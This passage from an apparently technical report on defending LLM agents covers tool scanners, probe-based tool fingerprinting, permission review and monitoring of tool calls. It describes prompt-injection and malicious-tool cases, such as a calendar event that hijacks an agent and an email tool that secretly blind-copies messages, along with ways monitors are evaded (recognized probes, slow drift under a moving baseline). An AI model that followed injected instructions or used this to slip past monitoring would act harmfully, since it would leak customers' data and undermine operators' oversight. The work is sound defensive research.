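Nobody can read 69 packages before every approval, so companies and marketplaces use automated scanners. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on the ClawHub marketplace at the end of May. VirusTotal checks a skill's bundled files with about 70 antivirus engines and against lists of known bad addresses. A static analyzer searches code and text for dangerous patterns, such as access to passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model and fixed rules to assess what the instructions would let an agent do.

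The scanners rarely flagged the same skill. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection, had warnings from all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a warning from only one scanner. For any two scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged.

Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners examine different things. ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills rated "suspicious". SkillSpector's warnings often concern how much authority a skill requests, which can be excessive even if the author is honest.

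These figures aren't detection rates, because a language model produces almost all of the final verdicts after receiving the scanners' results. A scanner's warning can therefore help cause the verdict that seems to confirm it. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a version with human labels. The disagreement between scanners doesn't depend on the verdicts, and it is large enough to rule out relying on any one scanner alone.

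Requiring all three to agree before blocking a skill would be worse, because it would let through more than 99% of the collection. Blocking every suspicious skill would remove 38% of it. A company can respond to each kind of warning differently, for example by rejecting a skill that contains known malware and having a person decide whether the agent needs the authority that SkillSpector flags. A clean result applies only to the files the scanners examined, so the company should record a hash of every file in the skill, including any setup guide, and scan again when one changes.

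### Comparing a tool's answers with recorded ones

A company that can't inspect a remote tool's code can still call the tool and check its answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this. When the company approves a tool, a program uses the tool's input format to generate valid test inputs, called probes, including extreme values and different combinations of optional fields. The program stores the tool's answers, up to 512 in the experiments with agents. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and puts the remaining fields in a fixed order.

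For a later check, the program secretly picks *m* of the stored probes at random and sends them to the tool again. It then calculates the average distance between the old and new answers,

*D* = (1/*m*) Σ *d*(*a*_i, *b*_i),

where *a*_i is the recorded answer to probe *i* and *b*_i is the new one. The distance *d* is 0 if the two answers are identical and at most 1, depending on how much of their structure and content differs.

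The same calculation can identify the right tool among several with the same description. The program chooses the tool with the smallest *D*, but selects none if that distance is too large or if the next tool is almost as close. Suppose two parcel trackers are both presented as the approved one, and the company sets a maximum distance of 0.20 and a minimum gap of 0.10 between the two distances. The distances below are invented.

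| Distance of tracker A | Distance of tracker B | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.45 | Use A |
| 0.00 | 0.04 | Refuse, because the probes barely distinguish the two |
| 0.38 | 0.60 | Refuse, because neither matches the recorded answers |

If only one tool is available, as when a provider updates a tool the company already uses, only the maximum distance applies.

The probes have to be secret because a malicious server that recognizes them could answer them correctly and change its other answers. Suppose the server gives the original answers to 90% of inputs. A fixed set of probes that falls entirely within that 90% would never reveal the change. With 48 secret random probes, the chance that at least one gets a changed answer is 1 − 0.9^48, or 99.4%.

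Each check reveals some of the secret probes to the server. If each check draws 48 of 512 stored probes, a server that records its calls will have received about 86% of them after 20 checks. The company can't safely replace them by recording new answers from the same server, because the server may have changed since approval. It is safer to store many more probes at approval than any one check needs.

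### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the tool with the smallest distance gives the right one with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2*N*/*δ*).

Here *m* is the number of probes, *N* is the number of candidate tools, and *δ* is the accepted risk of a wrong choice. The margin *γ* measures how clearly the wrong tools differ from the right one. It is the expected distance of the closest wrong tool minus that of the right tool. The right tool's expected distance can be above zero if its answers vary.

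The proof starts from the fact that a wrong tool can come first only if at least one measured average is off by *γ*/2 or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, limits the chance of an error that large to 2exp(−*mγ*²/2) for each tool. For *N* tools, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most *N* times this limit. Setting that product equal to *δ* and solving for *m* gives the bound.

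For 10 candidates, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, the calculation is

(2/0.5²) × ln(2 × 10/0.05) = 8 × ln(400) ≈ 47.9,

so the program needs 48 probes. It sends them to all ten tools, which makes 480 calls. The number of candidates has little effect on the number of probes: 1,000 candidates would require 85. The margin matters much more. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the requirement for ten candidates to 1,199 probes, more than twice as many as Chen and colleagues stored for any tool in their agent experiments.

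This bound applies when the program always chooses a tool. If it can also refuse, 48 probes still limit the risk of a wrong choice as long as the thresholds follow the theory, but the program may often refuse the right tool. Guaranteeing that it accepts the right tool at least 95% of the time takes four times as many probes, 192 in this example. The proof also assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that the answer to one probe doesn't affect the next. A shopping cart would break the second assumption because its contents depend on earlier calls.

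### What ProbeID detected

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 59 real tools from 16 published MCP servers, all with pinned versions, by repeating the same probes 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with updated content, and one recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed because the MCP software kit accepted a wide range of versions of another library, and a reinstallation brought in a newer version that worded its error messages differently. These three cases independently support Corelight's finding about dependencies.

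None of the seven changes was evidence of an attack. A company with these 59 tools would have investigated seven harmless changes in less than three months. After a refusal, someone should look at the tool, and the company has to record new answers if it accepts the change.

In another experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks with tools from four servers that the researchers had replaced with altered versions. Without ProbeID, the agent received wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, it received wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks. ProbeID refused 102 calls, but it refused none in 269 checks when the tools were unaltered.

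The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes didn't trigger the altered behavior. One tool worked with stored data, but its probes requested data without first creating it. The other tool's input format allowed only seven different probes. More checks of the same kind would not have helped. The benchmark's task score was perfect with or without the altered tools, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would not have noticed the change.

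A simpler method, exact comparison, checks only whether two answers are identical. It often worked better than the graded distance. In a separate test on eight altered tools whose changes the probes could reach, exact comparison rejected every altered version with 64 random probes, while the graded distance needed 512. But 16 of the 59 real tools gave varying answers to the same input, and exact comparison would raise false alarms on those tools unless the program removed or allowed for the variation. A company could use exact comparison for stable tools and the graded distance for the others.

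A full check can take 512 calls, or several minutes on a slow remote tool, which also limits how often a company can run it. The probes carry out the tool's real action, so the company needs a test account for any tool that changes or sends something. Otherwise, testing an email tool could mean writing to customers.

### A tool that answers correctly while leaking data

ProbeID compares only answers, so it can't detect a tool that returns the right answer and secretly sends the data elsewhere. After its malicious update, postmark-mcp still returned the usual success message, so the distance between its answers and the recorded ones would have been zero, however many probes the company used.

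To detect such a leak, the company has to observe what else the tool does. If the server is local, the company can run it in a sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. This would stop a parcel tracker from contacting an attacker's server, but it wouldn't stop the theft by postmark-mcp, because blind copies leave through the same mail service as the real emails. To catch that theft, the company could send messages from a test account and compare the recipients in the mail service's log with those the agent requested. If the server is remote, the company can't monitor the provider's connections to others, so it has to limit the data it sends to the provider.

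ProbeID also relies on the tool being safe when its answers are recorded. If the parcel tracker was already malicious at approval, ProbeID will only confirm that it hasn't changed.

### Reviewing the agent's combined permissions

A tool can pass every check described so far and still make an agent dangerous when combined with the agent's other tools. A post on MCP's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes risk as a property of all the tools in a session, not of any one server. It cites a demonstration that combined a calendar server, a code-execution tool and a malicious event description. Reading a calendar is usually harmless, but here it exposed an agent that could run commands to an outsider's instructions.

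MCP lets providers label their tools, for example as read-only or as able to contact outside systems. A company can't base its review on these labels, because a malicious provider can put a read-only label on a tool that deletes files. The specification tells clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. According to the post, no client showed the labels in its approval prompts as of March 2026.

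The company should therefore keep its own record of which private data each tool can return, who can write the text it returns, and where it can send data. When someone proposes a new tool, the reviewer checks whether adding it would give an agent all three conditions for a data leak: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could write, and a way to send data out. If so, the company can restrict the tool or give it to a separate agent that has no access to the private data.

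Updating an existing tool can create the same risk as adding a new one. Suppose the company has restricted its email tool to the address in the customer's account, and the provider then adds an optional field for copying in someone else. The definition's hash changes, but a reviewer who looks only at the email tool sees an ordinary, useful feature. Because the agent can also use the billing lookup and read old support tickets, a planted instruction could now make it send a customer's record to a stranger.

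A change in permissions also calls for a review, even if nobody installs or updates anything. A server may offer more tools to an account with wider permissions, so giving the agent's account a new role can add several tools at once. The review is also a good time to remove tools the agent no longer uses, which reduces the number of possible tool combinations.

### How often to ask for approval

Frequent approval requests take time, and people who see many harmless ones may stop reading them. According to the MCP post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxes instead. Little research directly measures how often people approve changed tools out of habit, so a company has to make its own estimate.

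Suppose 50 employees use agents with the same 40 tools, and each tool's definition changes once every two months, for a total of 20 changes a month. If the host sends every employee an approval request for every change, that makes 1,000 requests a month, which take over eight hours in total at 30 seconds each. One reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change needs less than three and a half hours.

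The single reviewer is also more likely to stop an attack. Suppose each employee has a 90% chance of rejecting a malicious change, which is generous for someone with 30 seconds to review it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 approves it is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. A central reviewer with the same skill would approve it 10% of the time. But that reviewer's mistake exposes all 50 employees, so changes to tools that handle private data or send messages warrant a second reviewer.

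Skipping the review of small edits would save little time and make attacks easy, because one sentence added to a tool's description can redirect every refund email. The company can safely skip reviewing changes to parts the model never receives, such as a tool's icon. For local servers, it can also reduce interruptions by locking the code and reviewing all but urgent fixes together once a month.

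Providers can change their remote tools at any time. The host has to withhold a tool while its changed definition awaits review, so the support assistant may be unable to track parcels until the next working day. If this happens often, the company may be better off running a locked copy of the tool on its own machines, where the provider offers one.

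## Detecting compromise from the agent's actions

Pinning a prompt, filtering a corpus and reviewing a tool each protect one route. But most serious harm requires the agent to take an action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, whichever route the attacker uses. A company can therefore look for signs of compromise in the agent's tool calls without knowing how the attack got in. Monitoring tool calls doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself. If a poisoned passage makes the support assistant give a customer a false telephone number in the chat, its tool calls still look normal.

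### What to log

The company has to arrange the logging itself, because the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to record tool calls, as Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) point out in *ChainWatch*. Each method needs different records:

| Method | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Each requested call with all its arguments, the customer's account, earlier calls in the run, and whether the rules allowed the call |
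| Baseline of normal calls | The same for several weeks of runs, with the source of each argument and the versions of all components |
| Sequence models | The order and time of the calls, their arguments and the tools' responses |
| Daily counts | Totals per tool, preferably from the mail or payment service |
| Reference tasks | The expected calls and results, the actual ones, and the versions of all components |
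| Replay | The full context of every model call, every tool response, and the settings |

Tool names alone are weak evidence of an attack. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on about 4,400 sessions, most of them with manipulated arguments or responses. With tool names, response lengths and hashed arguments, the AUROC was 0.64. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random clean one, and 0.5 is guessing. With the text of the arguments and responses, the AUROC was 0.92, and the detector caught 77% of attacks while flagging 11% of clean sessions. Attacks that changed only an argument, such as adding a recipient to a refund email, were the hardest to detect, with 37% caught in one test.

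A gateway between agents and tools can record the calls, but it normally doesn't receive the user's request, which is needed to judge whether a call made sense. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that reads the session files stored by programs such as Cursor and Claude Code, which contain the request, the agent's reasoning and the tool results. The system collects these files once an hour, so a malicious local server with the user's permissions could alter them before collection. A company can also keep the gateway's record, which that server can't edit.

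Such logs contain customers' data and sometimes passwords. Uber removes secrets where it can, lets only security staff read the logs and keeps them for 13 months. Long retention is useful because an attack may enter the system months before it acts.

### Rules on forbidden actions

The simplest detector is a list of what the agent may do. In *Progent* (2025), each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call. A program outside the model checks every call and blocks any that matches no rule. For example, if the rules let the support assistant send email only to the address on the customer's account, the program blocks email to any other address, even when the model has followed an injected instruction to send it.

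Some rules depend on earlier calls, such as "no second refund for the same order" or "no web requests after a billing lookup." *LEANGUARD* (2026) supports rules of this type and reports that they cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. In its telecom tasks, the agent completed as much ordinary work as before, but none of that work required changing data. An assistant that has to change data, for example to issue refunds, needs more permissive rules.

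*Sapien* (2026) compares rules that take history into account with a plain list of permitted tools. The paper assumes the worst case, in which a hijacked agent makes any permitted call that serves the attacker. On 949 attacks from AgentDojo, the plain list blocked 83% to 87% and the history-aware rules blocked 93% to 95%. In about four-fifths of the remaining attacks, the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as the body of a message to a permitted recipient, which a fixed rule can't evaluate.

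Rules also apply only to what the agent requests. When postmark-mcp added its blind copy, the agent had requested an ordinary email to the right person, so a rule would have allowed the request. Still, a blocked call is one of the better signs of compromise, because an unaltered support assistant has little reason to write to a stranger.

### A baseline of normal tool calls

Nobody can write a rule for every harmful action, so a company can also compare each run with past runs. A simple baseline records how often the agent calls each tool, how many calls a run takes, and where the arguments come from. A run that differs enough from these patterns triggers an alert.

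*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) builds a baseline of normal behavior from the sources of each action's arguments. Suppose a customer asks for a refund receipt. In normal runs, the recipient's address comes from the account record, so an address from a support ticket is unusual. A classifier allows or blocks the clear cases, and a list of known values from trusted sources settles some of the others. A language model decides the rest by comparing the action with the user's request. On two sets of test tasks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

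At 10,000 runs a day, that would still interrupt about 490 legitimate ones. The agent itself reports where each argument came from, and a hijacked agent may misreport it. Sequeira and colleagues also assume that the system prompt and the tools are trustworthy, so the results cover only instructions in retrieved data.

Averages over a whole run can hide a single bad step. *AgentDrift* (2026) provides 12,536 synthetic runs, some of them hijacked, and tests a simple detector that looks for outside recipients and suspicious words. The detector caught 88% of the runs that the attacker had taken over completely, but only 8% of those with one or two harmful steps among normal ones, and 23% of those in which the harmful step came later. It also flagged about 10% of harmless runs.

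### Sequences of calls and ChainWatch

A model that reads the calls in order can use information that averaging discards. Looking up a bill is normal, and so is sending an email, but a lookup followed by an email to a new address is suspicious.

ChainWatch is a design for detecting such patterns in MCP traffic. A proxy between the agent's program and its tool servers converts each call into 20 numbers. These describe the type of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, whether data moves between servers, the timing, and warning signs in the response, such as a changed tool definition. A hidden Markov model then assigns each call to one of six attack stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (sending data out).

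The stages are "hidden" because the proxy can only infer them from the calls. If *v*_t is the set of numbers for call *t* and *s*_t its stage, the model scores a possible series of stages by

π(*s*_1) *B*(*v*_1 | *s*_1) × ∏ *A*(*s*_{t−1}, *s*_t) *B*(*v*_t | *s*_t),

with the product running over all later calls. Here π gives the probability of each starting stage, *A* the probability of moving from one stage to the next, and *B* how well the numbers fit a stage. The likeliest series has the highest score. Five rules then examine the last ten calls. For example, one blocks a call that would send out data from a sensitive read within the previous five calls, and another warns of a jump of two or more stages.

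ChainWatch has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate. Narayan and colleagues describe a specification, not a working system, and chose the probabilities in *A* by hand. Instead of running an experiment, they traced five known attacks through the design, using illustrative values for the 20 numbers. All five would have raised a critical alert, which shows that the rules fit the attacks the researchers had in mind.

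One of the five scenarios also suggests where false alarms would come from. In it, an attacker makes a banking agent check the balance, list the payees, add a new one and transfer money. The agent would make the same four calls for a customer who wants to pay a new plumber. The two cases differ in what the customer asked for, but the proxy never receives the customer's request.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift. A small neural network that read the calls in order caught 68% of attacks and flagged 4.5% of harmless runs. A detector that used only totals caught 77% of attacks but flagged 19% of harmless runs. Reading the calls in order therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

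A detector that read the full text was almost perfect on AgentDrift, but neither it nor any other detector trained on AgentDrift could tell hijacked from clean runs in AgentDojo better than chance. Each kind of run in AgentDrift came from its own template and so had its own wording, and the full-text detector had apparently learned the templates. A good score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a company's own agents.

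### A cumulative sum of daily counts

Some attacks change each run so little that only the total gives them away. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over many days. If *x*_t is the count on day *t* and μ the normal average, the sum is

*S*_t = max(0, *S*_{t−1} + *x*_t − μ − *k*).

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up, and the maximum with 0 stops *S*_t from going negative on quiet days, which would hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when *S*_t exceeds a limit *h*.

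In this invented example, the support assistant normally sends 200 emails a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The company sets *k* = 5 and *h* = 40. From day 5, a changed tool makes the assistant send about 15 extra emails a day.

| Day | Emails sent | Emails − 205 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 207 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 193 | −12 | 0 |
| 4 | 203 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 214 | 9 | 9 |
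| 6 | 219 | 14 | 23 |
| 7 | 208 | 3 | 26 |
| 8 | 217 | 12 | 38 |
| 9 | 215 | 10 | 48, alarm |

A common limit for a single day's count is three standard deviations above the average, which here would be 230. No day came near it, but the sum passed 40 on the fifth day of the attack. If counts on normal days are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 days. A company that tracks 50 such counts would get about one false alarm a week.

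What a monitor counts matters more than its settings. Postmark-mcp's blind copies would have doubled the number of recipients in the mail service's log without changing the number of emails the agent requested. Counting emails per conversation also stops a busy week from looking like an attack, but no count will reveal an attacker who needs only one email.

The same statistic can work within a run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, adds up how far each step departs from what a model of healthy runs predicts. The detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a method that judges each step separately when at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. The failures tested were mostly artificial faults, such as loops and corrupted data. A hijacked agent may need only one or two steps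 to do harm.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, two of them compromised. Its detector catches 90% of compromised runs and flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised runs | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Clean runs | 100 | 9,898 | 9,998 |

On an average day, about 100 alerts are false and fewer than two are real. If π is the share of compromised runs, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

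π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*),

which comes to 1.8% here. Better detection barely helps, since catching every attack would raise it only to 2%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

Published tests rarely show this problem. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Their own detector based on totals had a respectable AUROC of 0.88. Yet if 2% of runs were compromised, a hundred times the share in the example, it would raise twelve false alerts for every true one.

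They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta that makes a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. It has the advantage of needing no training on either benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of compromised AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of clean ones. At 10,000 clean runs a day, that would mean about 380 false alerts. On AgentDrift, where some harmless runs are meant to look suspicious, it flagged 31% of the harmless runs.

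A second check can make the alerts manageable. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, a person has to read six or seven a day, of which one or two are real. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes, but a long, complicated session may well cause errors in both.

Grouping the alerts by component version also helps, because a changed component usually affects many runs. Twenty alerts from runs that share a day-old tool version deserve more urgent attention than a hundred spread over all versions of all tools, which are probably false alarms.

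### Ten months of alerts at Uber

Uber's system is the best-documented case of such monitoring in daily use. Over ten months, it grew to cover more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 sessions a day. One language model screens every session. Another investigates the suspicious ones and can consult the tools' source code, a list of known attacks and company policies. People then review any sessions that remain suspicious.

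The reviewers labeled 34% of the alerts as real problems, 17% as real but harmless (mostly from Uber's own security testers), and 49% as false. The 34% is far better than 1.8%, but the most common real problem was a password or key accidentally shared outside the company, and Li and colleagues say that most kinds of attack were exceedingly rare. The 34% is therefore weak evidence of how well the system detects hijacked agents, and nobody knows how many attacks it missed.

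Their benchmark gives a better idea of the system's accuracy. The system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, while three other detectors raised 30 to 40. By the same calculation as for a clean record, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.15%, or 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The test used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current, and newer models might catch more.

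Alerts also often appeared only after a secret had left the company, so Uber added a check that searches prompts for text that looks like a password or key before they are sent. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were genuine. For known patterns like these, a simple rule that acts in time is more useful than a sophisticated detector that reports the leak afterward.

### When normal behavior changes

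Legitimate updates also set off these detectors. If the company starts sending customers a confirmation email after every refund, the count of outbound emails rises just as it would in an attack. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the familiar tools, as if each one were new, the false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector based on totals and from 4.5% to 74% for the sequence model. Hiding some names at random during training, which takes little extra work, kept the sequence model's rate between 5% and 7%.

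Changing an agent's model can also cause false alarms. Dubey fitted a monitor to agents running on one model and then used it on agents running on another, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting the monitor on the new model's runs made it work well again.

If the update is malicious, refitting trains the detector to classify the attack as normal. The new baseline should therefore come from reviewed runs in a test environment, and the company should keep the old baseline for comparison.

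Slow changes can enter a baseline even when nobody refits it. Many monitors compare each day with the average of the past 30 days. If an attacker raises the daily count by one email every four days, the count stays only about four emails above that moving average. That is below the allowance of five, so the cumulative sum doesn't tend to grow, yet after a year the assistant sends 91 extra emails a day. With the average fixed at 200, the sum would pass 40 after about 38 days. A company can run both versions and let only a person reset the fixed average, after checking why the count has grown.

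### Reference tasks

A reference task is one whose right result the company already knows, so the company can check the agent's actions without first defining normal behavior. For example, it might ask the support assistant to refund a test customer for a double charge. A program then checks that the assistant looked up the right account, refunded the right amount and wrote only to the test address. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends checking the tool call and its arguments this way because the wording of a correct answer varies.

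*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or much of the document collection changes. An agent with remote tools also needs scheduled reruns, perhaps nightly, because a provider can change a tool without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change at the provider. A single failure could also be due to chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

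Running each test task many times can help distinguish a compromised agent from one that sometimes fails by chance. If each of 40 tasks normally succeeds 95% of the time, running each once a night produces two failures on average. The company can instead run each task 20 times and raise an alarm when any task fails six or more times. The chance of a false alarm across all 40 tasks is then about 1.3%. A single email to an unknown address should also raise the alarm.

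Reference tasks miss any trigger they don't contain, such as the phrase that activates a poisoned chat template or the question that retrieves a poisoned passage, however often the company repeats them. The company can make detection more likely by regularly adding recent customer questions, with personal details removed. Some tasks should also run long enough to make many tool calls, because the Deadbugz server changed its definitions only after three calls. For local components, the company can set the test system's clock forward to look for date triggers. These methods won't find a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

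### Finding the component that changed

An alert shows that a run went wrong but doesn't identify the component that caused it. The company can trace the cause only if the program stores component hashes with every run. These should cover the prompt template and its slot values, the chat template, instruction files, retrieved passages, saved memories, tool definitions, installed packages and the program itself. For a hosted model, the company can record only the version name the provider gives. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that a hosted model's weights and routing can change without notice. The company also needs to keep copies of old component versions, because hashes can identify them but can't recreate them.

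Comparing the suspect run's list with that of the last good run gives the suspects. If only one component differs, the company can investigate it directly. Otherwise, it can replay the run in a sandbox with test accounts, restoring some components to their earlier versions each time. Restoring one at a time takes up to eight tests for eight suspects. Restoring half of them takes three. In this example, the support assistant sent a refund email to an outside address, and the components that changed were:

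1. the prompt template
2. the policy pages
3. the old support tickets
4. the email tool
5. the parcel tracker
6. the billing lookup
7. the agent's memory
8. the program that runs the agent

| Test | Restored to earlier versions | Outside email in the replays? | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | No | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 5 | No | 5, the parcel tracker |

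All other components keep their new versions in each test. Doubling the number of suspects adds only one more test.

The agent may not repeat the harmful act in every replay. If it does so 30% of the time when the cause is present, there is still a 4% chance (0.7^9) that the act won't appear in any of nine replays. The company should therefore replay the original configuration several times first to estimate how often the act occurs, and use that rate to decide how many further replays to run.

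This search can also give an incomplete answer when the harm depends on a combination of components. If the harm requires both the new billing lookup and the new email tool, restoring either one stops it, so the search will identify only the one it reaches. A final test can detect this by restoring everything except the identified component. If the harm doesn't return, that component causes it only in combination with another.

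### When replay fails

A replay needs the same tool responses as the original run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replays that feed the agent its recorded responses from replays that call the live systems, which may give different results because the world has changed. By the time of the investigation, the customer has her refund, somebody has closed the ticket, and a remote tool may have changed again. An attacker who learns of the investigation can also restore the tool's original behavior, in which case a harmless replay doesn't show that the original run was harmless.

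Recorded responses solve part of this problem. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a program that replays some steps from the record and runs the others live, and tests it on six small incidents with simulated models. Tests that replayed every step from the record gave the same result whether or not the faulty tool had been repaired, because the tool never ran. The suspected component therefore has to run live, which is impossible if it exists only on a provider's server and the provider has replaced it. The company can still restore the old tool definition, which it has stored as text, and test whether that definition misled the model. If the server's code caused the harm, the recorded responses are the only evidence left.

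A restored component may also lead the agent to make calls it didn't make in the original run, and the record has no responses for those. Chawla and Koul's program stops when the number of calls to a recorded step differs from the original run, but it doesn't detect calls made in a different order. A tool that reads the clock or a database can return different results for the same input, and a call not marked for recording runs live without warning.

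If replay is impossible, the company can compare runs that have an update with runs that don't. Suppose it gives each update to a tenth of its runs for the first few days. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 1,000 daily runs with a new parcel tracker should produce about ten alerts a day. If they produce 60 while the alert rate in the other runs stays at 1%, the tracker is the likely cause, and the company can withdraw it before working out what it does. This works only if the company chooses the runs that get the update at random and no other component changes in those runs.
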